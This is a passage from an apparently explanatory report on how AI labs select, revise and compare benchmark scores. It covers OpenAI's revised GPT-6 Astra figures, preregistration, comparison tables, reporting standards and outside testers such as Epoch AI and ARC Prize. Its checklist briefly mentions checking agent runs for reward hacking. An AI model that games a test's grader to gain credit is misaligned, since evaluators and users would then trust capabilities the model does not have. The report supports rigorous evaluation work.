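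Readers can't tell from a table whether a lab chose scores from different versions of a model. Suppose one version scores 80% on coding and 60% on conversation, and another scores 70% and 75%. If the lab lists 80% and 75% under one name, it is reporting a pair of scores that neither version achieved.

### Quoting the best setting

A lab can also select among settings of a single model. OpenAI's post on GPT-6 Astra has a note under its tables: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published post gave 99.9%. ARC Prize got the first score at maximum reasoning effort and the second at high effort, using the same harness, so OpenAI may have switched to the higher score.

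The change hardly matters when both scores are near 100%, but on other tests the rule gives a model the same kind of bonus as publishing only its best trial. With one run at each of six equally good effort levels, and as much variation between runs as on SWE-bench Verified, the bonus averages about 1.9 points, while a rival with only one run gets no bonus. Labs would compare models more fairly if they chose one level for each model in advance, such as the highest that customers can buy, or published the scores at every level.

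### The GPT-6 Astra figures that changed

OpenAI published, withdrew, and republished the Astra post on the afternoon of September 3, 2026. Forlini, a reporter at *Fortune*, compared archived copies and found that five metrics had changed. OpenAI told her that the withdrawal was unrelated to the benchmark figures, but that it couldn't disclose the reason.

| Test | Model | First version | Changed to | On September 5 |
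|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench (June-Aug 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
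| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Many people probably saw the changed figures first, because the post wasn't widely visible until late that afternoon. For them, Astra led Fable 5.1 by almost 20 points on FrontierMath instead of 10. (Fable's score was 83% when Forlini checked on September 4, and 87.8% again a day later.)

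The Next Web wrote that the changes mostly favoured OpenAI, which fairly describes launch day but not the final table. By September 5, only three changes remained. Astra had gained 0.2 points on one test, and Anthropic's models had gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on another.

OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. This explanation is plausible for the coding score and may also account for the FrontierMath results. Fable's three scores there match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41, and separate runs can differ by a few problems. The explanation fits the hallucination rates less well, because both models' rates fell by two or three points together and then returned to exactly their original values. That looks more like a switch between two versions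 of the test or its scoring.

OpenAI told Forlini that Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. In a footnote to its post, OpenAI says the other score, 5.5%, is an artifact of a turn limit that customers wouldn't face. If both statements are true, neither score is what a customer would get.

Forlini also asked outside researchers. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, who had criticised the lack of detail about the hallucination test, said a company can quickly re-run tests under different conditions and that doing so is "better for their marketing". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because the checkpoint, settings, harness and grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. But he wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revised a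 score.

Without such a report, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was correcting errors or looking for better numbers. Chen's defence also raises the concern that, if the checkpoint is still changing just before launch, some published scores may come from one that customers never received.

### When to stop re-running

Re-running a test is often legitimate, but deciding when to stop based on the results can bias what a lab reports. Suppose Lab A's and Lab B's models are equally accurate on a benchmark, so that each is equally likely to lead on any run. If Lab A runs the test up to three times and stops as soon as its model is ahead, it has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of getting a lead to report. If it instead averaged three planned runs, the chance would be 50%.

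Significance testing doesn't fully prevent selective reporting. Suppose a lab adds data in equal batches, checks for a significant difference after each one, and stops when it finds one. With up to five checks at the 95% level, two equally good models have about a 14% chance of appearing significantly different, compared with 5% for a single check.

A lab should decide in advance how many times it will run a benchmark and which faults, such as a server failure or a wrong setting, justify another run. It should not repeat a run because the score was disappointing, and it should apply the same rules to every model in the comparison.

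### Fixing the plan before testing

The simplest protection is to write down the plan before testing the model. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends this kind of preregistration to stop researchers from presenting only their positive results. For a launch, the plan should list the benchmarks, the models and their settings, the number of runs, the scoring rules and the valid reasons for a re-run.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), for example, the researchers locked their predictions, prompts, pass criteria and grading scripts in a file before collecting any data. They also recorded the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Any later version gets its own hash, and the researchers must flag the change when they report results based on it.

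A lab that wants to keep its plan from rivals could publish a hash of the plan first and the plan itself at launch. Readers could then check that the lab hadn't edited the plan in between. They still couldn't tell whether the lab had run the tests before writing the plan, or had prepared several plans and revealed the most flattering. Depositing a single plan with an outside organisation would prevent the lab from choosing among several.

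A lab can avoid selecting tests based on their results by choosing them before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its method on March 25, 2026, along with rules for which future models would qualify. Its main result came from the first model to qualify, xAI's Grok 4.20, and it treated five later models as follow-ups. A lab could similarly publish the core tests for its next flagship model when it launches the current one.

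Some tests will turn out to be broken or too easy, and a new model may have skills that nobody planned to measure. The lab can still add tests, as long as it lists them separately and says they were chosen later. If it drops a test, it should explain why and report any score it already has. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) includes a good list of such changes. The researchers amended their plan three days after registering it. They disclosed that they had dropped a model and cancelled a human review, and they withdrew the claims that depended on that review.

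The lab should then publish every result in the plan, including the declines. A launch post can show a selection if it links to the full list and mentions the largest declines alongside the largest gains.

### Logging runs and re-testing the chosen version

A lab should log every run, including abandoned ones, so that it can show how it arrived at a score. Each entry should give the date, checkpoint, settings, reason for the run and result. At a minimum, the lab should publish how many versions and settings it tried on each benchmark.

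The number of versions a lab tested can change how much of a lead is due to chance. On the new 500-task version of the coding benchmark, Lab A's model scored 80.0% and Lab B's scored 77.0%. If Lab A tested only one version of its model, the earlier calculation still applies. If it instead tested ten equally good versions on those tasks and kept the best, and chance moves each version's score by about 1.5 points, the winner's score is on average 2.3 points too high. That would account for most of the three-point lead.

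Lab A could correct for this by testing its chosen version and Lab B's model on 500 fresh tasks. If they scored 78.2% and 77.4%, Lab A should report those scores, because it didn't use the fresh tasks to choose its model. If no new tasks are available, Lab A can divide the original 500 tasks at random before testing, use one half to choose a version and report the score on the other. That would make the standard error of the lead about 1.4 times as large, because the reported score would come from only 250 tasks.

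The chosen version must also be the one customers get. The software for the physics study checks the model's identifier after every request and stops if the identifier is wrong. A lab can do the same, then repeat the test through its public service at launch. If the released checkpoint differs from the one tested earlier, the post should include the released checkpoint's score.

### Revising a published score

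Labs will sometimes need to correct a score after launch, and readers should be able to see what changed. On October 12, 2026, Arena changed how it scores agents' use of the command line. In its public log, it described the old method, explained that this method gave no credit to a model that made no mistakes, described the new method, and warned that many models had moved. In a less useful entry from July, Arena recorded that Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards now counted only votes from July 1 onwards, but didn't explain why.

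A revision note can be short. For one of the changes to the Astra post, OpenAI could have written: "September 5, 2026: We changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench (June-Aug 2026) from 11.5% back to 5.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy." The note should include the old figure because reporters and other labs may already have copied it.

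## Writing the comparison table and its notes

A launch table usually has one column for the new model and several for rivals' models. The lab knows exactly how it got its own scores but may know very little about how its rivals got theirs. It has to decide which scores can share a row and what readers need to know about them.

### Filling in a rival's score

A lab can copy the score its rival published, run the rival's model itself, or leave the cell empty. Each is defensible in some cases, and each needs its own label.

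| Choice | When it makes sense | Example of a label |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the score | The rival used the same tasks, harness and budget, or the lab can't get access to the model | "Reported by Lab B, March 3. Lab B's harness, high effort." |
| Run the model | The lab wants to rank models and can buy access | "Run by Lab A through Lab B's public service, March 10. Shared harness, high effort." |
| Leave it empty | Nobody has a score from comparable conditions | "Not run", "Not published" or "Refused most tasks" |

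Copying a rival's published score costs nothing, and nobody can accuse the lab of running the rival's model badly, since the rival had every reason to get a high score. But the score may come from a different set-up or an outdated model, as when Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with year-old results for GPT-4. The lab should copy from the original table and record the date. When GPT-6 Astra came out, François Chollet of ARC Prize posted that it had scored 66% with the standard harness, while ARC Prize's own table gave 62.7%. The Next Web sensibly treated the table as the primary record. The date matters because published scores can change, as several in OpenAI's Astra post did.

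A lab that runs the rival's model itself can match the conditions, but it may tune its own model more carefully. Suppose changes to the prompt typically move any model's true score by 2 points in either direction. Lab A tries 20 prompts on its own model and keeps the best, but gives Lab B's model one standard prompt. Lab A's model gains about 3.7 points on average, which is more than its 3.0-point lead on the new version of the coding benchmark. The gain is real, since customers who used the same prompt would benefit too, but Lab B's model would probably have gained about as much if Lab A had also tried 20 prompts on it.

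*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends tuning on one set of tasks and reporting scores from another. It suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test as a starting point, and recording every change. A lab that compares models should also try the same number of prompts on each.

A fault in the service that runs the rival's model may also lower its score. The network advises testers to check for this by comparing early results with the developer's published scores. However, it suggests doing so on the exploratory set, which may contain only two to five tasks and would reveal only a gross failure. A sample of 100 tasks would detect a ten-point shortfall about two-thirds of the time. If Lab A measures 70% for a model, Lab B reports 77% for it on the same tasks, and Lab A can't find the cause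 of the difference, Lab A should print both figures.

An empty cell is better than a misleading number. *Evaluation Cards* collected about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Labs that neither copy published scores nor run rivals' models will therefore have many empty cells.

Blank cells can also mislead readers. Suppose Lab A's model scores 80%, 60% and 40% on three benchmarks, for an average of 60%. Lab B's model scores 78% and 58% on the first two and has no score on the third, so its average is 68%. Lab B's model has the higher average, despite scoring lower on both shared benchmarks, because the hardest benchmark is left out. A lab should average only the benchmarks on which every model has a score. It should also explain each blank, because it could otherwise quietly leave out rivals' scores on benchmarks where they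 would beat its own model.

### Correcting the Astra and Sol comparison

Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, while Sol used the Standard harness, which doesn't. The Next Web made this comparison in its launch coverage and again in a follow-up article about whether Astra matched human performance. It later explained the mistake and gave the two models' scores on the same harness.

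| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed harnesses, as widely reported | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92.1 points (12.8 times) |
| Standard harness for both | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 points (8.0 times) |
| Provider Adapter for both | No comparable score | 99.9% | Unknown |

The change of harness accounts for 37 of the 92 points in the reported gap. Without that change, Astra's improvement is still very large, but about eightfold instead of thirteenfold.

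Ratios are a poor way to express the difference between two scores, because when one score is near zero, a small change in it has a large effect on the ratio. If Sol had scored two points higher, the matched ratio would have fallen from 8.0 to 6.4, while the gap would have narrowed only from 55 points to 53.

A lab could mention an estimate of the missing score in the text but shouldn't put it in the table, because it's only a guess. OpenAI's memory settings multiplied Sol's score on the public games by 2.9. If they did the same on the semi-private games, Sol would score about 22% with the Provider Adapter, and Astra's advantage would be between fourfold and fivefold.

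The matched pair also needs a note with each model's reasoning effort and a warning that each score comes from one run and that the spending limits may have differed.

A footnote about the harness probably wouldn't have prevented the error, since people copy two neighbouring numbers without the footnote. The harness should be in the row's label, and scores from different harnesses should be in different rows.

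The label should also identify which version of the test was used. Reed and colleagues describe how OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. OpenAI had the models choose a single answer to each question, and both scored 59%. The test's maker, SecureBio, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A row labelled only with the test's name could show the two models tied or o3 nine points ahead, depending on the version.

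The same problem affects comparisons with people. Reed and colleagues redrew a chart of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results to include scores from human experts, but the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had. Their caption explains this, but anyone who copied the bars without it would be comparing two different tests.

*Evaluation Cards* deals with this by giving each score a full path. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" becomes a record that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured its accuracy on MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family. A launch table doesn't need all five levels, but it should include the version, the subset and the scoring rule.

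### The finished row for Lab A and Lab B

Lab A can now replace the row in its launch post that compared 80.1% with 77.0%. For the new row, it uses the new version of the coding benchmark, on which it tested only one version of its own model.

| Benchmark | Lab A's model | Lab B's model | Lab A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark 2.0.0, shared harness | 80.0% (400 of 500) | 77.0% (385 of 500) | 3.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.3) |

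These notes would go directly below the table:

1. Outside test with public tasks, released after both labs had finished training. Lab A did not fund it.
2. Lab A ran the released version of each model at the highest reasoning effort that customers can buy. It used Lab B's public service.
3. Neither lab wrote the harness. It keeps each model's private reasoning between commands and has no internet access. Both models had the same prompt, and Lab A did not tune it for either.
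4. Each model had one attempt per task and spent about $2 per task on average. The limit was $10, and runs that reached it counted as failures (four for Lab A's model, six for Lab B's).
5. The interval is paired by task. It does not account for changes in harness or budget, or cover tasks from other software projects.
6. Lab A reviewed every task that either model failed and the transcripts of both models' successes, using rules it had set beforehand. It removed no tasks and disqualified no runs.
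7. On the previous version of the benchmark, Lab B's model did better at $1 per task (74.0% to 71.2%). The full record includes the result for every task.

Lab B's 77.0% happens to match the score in the original launch post, but that score came from older tasks and Lab B's own harness. Without the notes, a reader could assume that Lab A had copied the number from that post.

The evidence supports the headline "On 500 new coding tasks, our model solved 80.0% and Lab B's solved 77.0%, using the same harness and about $2 per task." It doesn't support "Our model is a more reliable software engineer than Lab B's," because the tasks are mostly bug fixes from 12 projects, which is a small part of software engineering, and Lab B's model may score higher at a lower budget.

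"Reliable" is a problem too, because each model tried each task only once. Princeton University's comment to NIST warns against presenting a single run as evidence of reliable capability. Princeton researchers tested 14 leading models over more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. To claim reliability, Lab A would have to run each task several times and report how often each model repeated its successes.

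### What the reporting standards ask for

Several groups have published lists of what a lab or tester should report. OpenAI wrote its May 2026 list for outside evaluators. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which drew on consultations with 23 experts, is for the parts of system cards that cover chemical and biological risks. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) proposes a short card that developers would fill in for each model. The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* is a public database from the EvalEval Coalition that gathers results that others have published and flags what is missing.

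Governments have written guidance too. The international network published its first document on best practice in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In January 2026, NIST released the initial public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, and took comments until March 31. NIST doesn't appear to have finished the guidance, and the network's July document still links to the draft. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another initial draft, on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is open for comments until February 22.

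| Standard | What it asks for | Main gap when comparing models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's list | The claim, task content, tested system, budget, elicitation and validity checks | Doesn't list statistical uncertainty |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | 28 criteria, including an example question, grading, number of runs, uncertainty and a human baseline | Judges one model's risk and doesn't set rules for ranking |
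| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Objectives, test settings, uncertainty, results for each task and qualified claims | Voluntary and apparently unfinished |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Identical scoring, separate tuning tasks, and records of model version, provider, settings and code | Leaves out agents and the interpretation of results |
| Dhar and colleagues' card | The ability tested, benchmark, metric, prompting method and footnotes | Has no fields for harness, budget or uncertainty |
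| *Evaluation Cards* | Settings needed for a re-run, documentation, who reported the score and whether others got the same | Can show only what someone has already published |

OpenAI's list is the most useful for agents because it covers the harness and budget in detail, but it needs to be combined with STREAM's requirement to report uncertainty. Dhar and colleagues' card has the best layout for simple tests. It puts zero-shot scores, where the model sees no worked examples, in one column and scores from other methods in another, so readers don't compare them by accident.

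Official guidance fills some of the remaining gaps. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the NIST draft treats internet access as a particularly important choice. In separate advice on cheating, NIST suggests that each benchmark have standard rules for what agents may do. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), includes conflicts of interest among the things to report, and does so more plainly than any of the other lists.

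Together, the lists make a checklist short enough to use on release day.

| Item | What to report | Essential for a ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the result shows what a system can do or ranks it against others | Yes |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, subset, number of tasks and answer format | Yes |
| Scoring | Metric, grader, and how refusals and errors count | Yes |
| System | Checkpoint, provider, reasoning effort and active safeguards | Yes |
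| Harness | Version, prompt, tools and internet access | Yes |
| Budget | Attempts, limits, average cost and how many runs reached a limit | Yes |
| Tuning | How many set-ups the tester tried for each model, and on which tasks | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs and an interval for the difference | Yes |
| Checks | Leaks, faulty tasks and reward hacking, with their effect on each score | Yes |
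| Interests | Who wrote, funded and ran the test, and who can see the tasks | No |
| Example | One task and a good answer | No |
| Task results | Passes and failures for each task | No |
| Baseline | How people did on the same version of the test | No |

An item is essential if a mismatch could reverse the ranking. Lab A and Lab B have already swapped ranks because of differences in the harness, the budget and the check for reward hacking. The other items help readers decide what a score means and how much to trust it, but two scores can be comparable without them.

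To rank models, a lab must test them under the same conditions, but it doesn't always have to publish those conditions. If it wants to keep a prompt secret, it can state that every model received the same one. Readers would have to take its word for that, but they would know what it was claiming.

### How labs measure up

Reed and colleagues used 23 of STREAM's criteria to assess three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each criterion by the report that handled it best. By that measure, the labs together fully met eight criteria, partly met eight and missed seven.

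No single test came close to that combined result. The table gives the best-documented test in each report.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 that applied | 55% |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | 26% |

Many of the gaps would be easy to fill, because another lab had already published the same kind of information. For example, Google's report left out human scores on the virology test, while the other two reports included them.

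The criteria that all three labs missed are harder. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of what results would have led the lab to a different conclusion about risk. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" but didn't show one, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. That difference matters a great deal for assessing the danger.

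All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading the labs against their own standard. To reduce the risk of bias, they had two people assess most of the tests independently and sent the results to the companies for comment. Their sample is small and more than a year old, and they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. But some basic omissions persist. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give the number of items in its hallucination test, which is one of STREAM's simplest requirements.

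*Evaluation Cards* is more recent and far broader, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum length of the model's output was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every record of an agent test lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

Developers recorded their basic settings less completely than outsiders did. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both had reported a score, the developers' records contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them.

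These figures probably overstate how much labs conceal. The database draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions, so it can miss a setting that a lab disclosed in a footnote or a long PDF. OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, for instance, gives the number of tasks and attempts on SWE-bench Verified. Even so, a setting this hard to find is of little use to someone comparing models.

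The database has 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. The share was only 7.2% among all pairs of model and benchmark with scores from several parties, so the rate depends heavily on how one counts. Some differences will be noise and others will come from harnesses or budgets, but so many settings are missing that readers usually can't tell which.

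### Whether detail leaks answers, aids misuse or goes unread

Labs have some good reasons to withhold information. Published tasks can end up in training data, and a detailed account of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could help someone else do the same.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes dividing the details of biological safety tests by who should see them. The Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI labs.

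The public would get the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. It would also get an example question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. Trusted experts, government agencies and other developers would see the full threat model, the detailed methods and the techniques used to strengthen the model. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets would stay with the developer and those who need them to manage the risk, such as a government agency.

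Under this scheme, a lab could publish most of the checklist even for a biological test. For a public benchmark, the Forum recommends reporting the methods and results in full. The proposal covers only biological safety, so it gives labs no reason to hide the reasoning effort or budget used to get a coding score.

The main disagreement is about how much labs should publish about elicitation. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted labs to publish their techniques, but too few agreed for the Forum to include them in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent or general principles, such as whether the model had tools. That would be enough for some comparisons. For example, a lab could say that it spent 40 hours on each model without explaining what it did. STREAM proposes that labs show the sensitive details to an independent body and publish that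 body's statement about them.

Some experts also want labs to disclose more about their methods when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because such a claim is only as reliable as the effort to find the ability, and a failed attempt is less useful to an attacker than a successful one. One drawback is that if a lab publishes its methods only when the results are reassuring, outsiders can guess that the results were worrying whenever the methods are missing.

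Most items on the checklist, such as the number of questions, the harness and the budget, reveal nothing about the tasks, so publishing them can't leak answers or contaminate a model's training data. Publishing a single example question carries some risk, but much less than publishing the whole test. ISED recommends withholding a large proportion of the tasks, since developers could use published ones to generate similar training material.

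The last objection is that nobody reads long reports. Dhar and colleagues agree that system cards are often too long and technical for the people who need them. They argue that a card should be "easy to write, easy to understand, and hard to miss", and should appear wherever people download or buy access to the model. To test the idea, they filled in a card for OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Although the model is unusually open, they had to search through several tables and other researchers' papers, and found that each benchmark used different prompting conditions.

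*Evaluation Cards* offers two views of the same record. One shows researchers which settings are missing, while the default view might show the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." *Evaluation Cards* interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, who were generally positive. But neither project has yet shown that its cards improve people's decisions, so the case for short summaries rests mostly on common sense.

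A lab can serve both kinds of reader by using the row's label for conditions that could change the ranking, short notes for the other essential details, and a linked record for everything else. Lab A's seven notes take about a minute to read.

### Whether any rule requires this

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice seems to have the clearest requirement. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test measures what it is supposed to), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can get the same result).

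The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The requirement is in the chapter on safety and security, so it doesn't obviously apply to a coding score in a launch post. NIST's guidance is also voluntary.

A rule could also produce disclosure that isn't much use. Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a regulator by publishing something incomplete or flattering. The reproducibility requirement offers some protection, since a lab would struggle to show that others could repeat a test without recording the model version, harness, settings and budget. A lab that follows the code will therefore have most of the checklist on file for its safety tests, and could keep the same records for the benchmarks in its launch table with little extra work.

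## Having outsiders run or check the results

Even if a lab completes the whole checklist, readers may still have to take its word for the result. An outside tester can check the score by running the same benchmark on the same model. How useful this is depends on how inaccurate labs' own scores tend to be and how well outsiders do the testing.

### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond scores of eight models, one from each developer, with the scores it got in its own runs. For each model, it tested whether the gap was larger than chance would explain. None was. (Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven are self-reported.)

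| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in points | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
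| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations, but each test could detect only gaps of roughly 4 to 6 points or more. If a lab had inflated its score by 4 points, a typical test in this table would have missed it about two-thirds of the time.

Epoch AI also probably assumed too much noise. Its standard errors, which run from 2.0 to 3.2 points, include variation from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. But the labs and Epoch AI used the same questions, so most of that variation cancels out when their scores are compared. The seven gaps for self-reported scores support this, with a standard deviation of only 1.0 point.

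Those seven scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. The gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0 points, so the standard error of their average is 1.0/√7, or about 0.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.1 points. Labs' scores are therefore probably slightly higher, but seven models is a small sample, and a cruder test that only counts how many gaps are positive (six of seven) wouldn't reach significance.

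One point on GPQA Diamond is about two questions, and labs could gain that much honestly by knowing the best settings for their own models. A one-point difference still matters in a close ranking. A lab that compares its self-reported score with independent scores for its rivals may be giving itself a one-point advantage.

The result may not carry over to other benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is so simple to run that a lab and an outsider have few ways to run it differently. The gap between their scores can be far larger when the harness does more, as Brand and Denain found with a DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Verified.

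### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

A well-known disagreement between a lab and an outside tester began in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark OpenAI had funded. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let the model use an unusually large amount of computing power on the problems.

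OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI tested the released model and published its results on April 18, 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The model scored about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* gives the explanations that Epoch AI, ARC Prize and OpenAI offered.

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |
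| Model | A version from before the release | The released o3 |
| Computing | "Aggressive" settings | Probably less |
| Harness | OpenAI's own, possibly stronger | Epoch AI's own |
| Problems | Possibly an older set of 180 | A newer set of 290 |

Chance can't plausibly explain a 15-point gap on sets of this size, and the different problems probably don't explain all of it either. Scoring 25% on the older set of 180 problems means 45 correct answers, while the released model's 10% on the newer set of 290 means 29. If the newer set included all the older problems, and all 29 of those correct answers were to older problems, the released model would have scored 16% on the older set. Differences in the model, harness or computing power would then have to account for the other nine points.

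ARC Prize, which had tested an earlier version of o3, said the released model was different and that every computing level on sale was smaller than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ.

Epoch AI's result does not mean that OpenAI made up its score, since the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. But for four months, customers had no outside FrontierMath result for the version of o3 they would be able to buy, and the figure they had heard was two and a half times what that version scored. Outsiders should therefore test the released model even when the lab is honest.

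### How ARC Prize tests models

The ARC Prize Foundation has one of the more detailed public policies for outside testing. It keeps the scored tasks hidden, as described earlier, and its other rules mainly cover money and publication.

The foundation names all its donors, which include AI labs. Board members and staff must disclose any shares, advisory roles or job offers from a lab whose models it tests, and must stay out of decisions about testing that lab or publishing its results. Three outside academics review the policy and the scoring method, but not individual results.

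When a lab submits an unreleased model, the foundation publishes the score within 30 days of the model's release. If the model is already public, the 30 days start when testing ends. Sponsors can't extend the deadline. This stops a lab from hiding a bad score for a model it sells, but the policy sets no deadline for a model that is never released. A lab could in principle have several candidates tested and release the best one, as companies did on Chatbot Arena. The foundation discourages this by telling labs that its tests are not a development tool, but publishing every score would be a stronger protection.

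The foundation runs each test once instead of averaging several runs. That saves money and prevents anyone from choosing the best of several runs, but it makes the score noisier. If the foundation can't complete a run at some level of reasoning effort, it promises to say so and explain why. It also publishes its testing software and replays of the ARC-AGI-3 games that show each move a model made.

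### The $10,000 limit and the Astra runs

All 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra that ARC Prize published went over the foundation's limit of $10,000 per run. Together they cost about $358,500.

ARC Prize doesn't seem to have explained the exception publicly. It calculates costs at retail prices but accepts free API credits from labs, so it may have paid less than the calculated cost. But the written limit makes no allowance for credits, and ARC Prize still states in its leaderboard notes that the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The policy page links to the Astra results, so ARC Prize must have revised it after the launch and left the limit in place.

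The spending limit could affect rankings. If ARC Prize enforces the hard maximum per game announced in June, splitting $10,000 equally over the 55 semi-private games would allow about $182 per game. Astra's cheapest run averaged $315 per game, if the number of games was still 55. A rival stopped at $182 would lose credit for levels it might have solved with Astra's budget. ARC Prize could resolve this by stating the limit that applied to each run and whether every lab can have the same one.

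### Other outside testers

Artificial Analysis runs the same benchmarks on many labs' models and combines the results into an index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in the current version, 5.0.1. A lab can't leave out the benchmarks on which its new model got worse, and this is how the declines in Astra's results came to light.

The index changes often. In August 2026, version 4.1.1 introduced new grading models, which raised scores slightly without changing the rankings much (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.2 followed in September and included a test that draws on 4,592 pages of documents and gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Under this rule, a model with a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria would pass only about 60% of the time. A lab that quotes the index should therefore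 give the version number and should not compare an August score with one from November.

The US government now also offers a testing service. In July, NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on what it calls blind data, meaning data that developers never see. Organisations with unpublished data can submit it along with a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes each score with a measure of uncertainty.

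So far the programme is small, having begun with three tests and results from one model. The first tasks use images to study quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos (NIST describes them as tests for models that handle both images and text), so they reveal little about coding or office work. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that performance on these tasks may not carry over to new ones. It tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so a lab can't count on a result by launch day. But NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks, and a test whose data never leaves the tester would avoid much of the contamination that has spoiled public benchmarks.

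The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers, has written a standard called AEF-1 for how its members should work. One member, SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, has published how it follows the standard.

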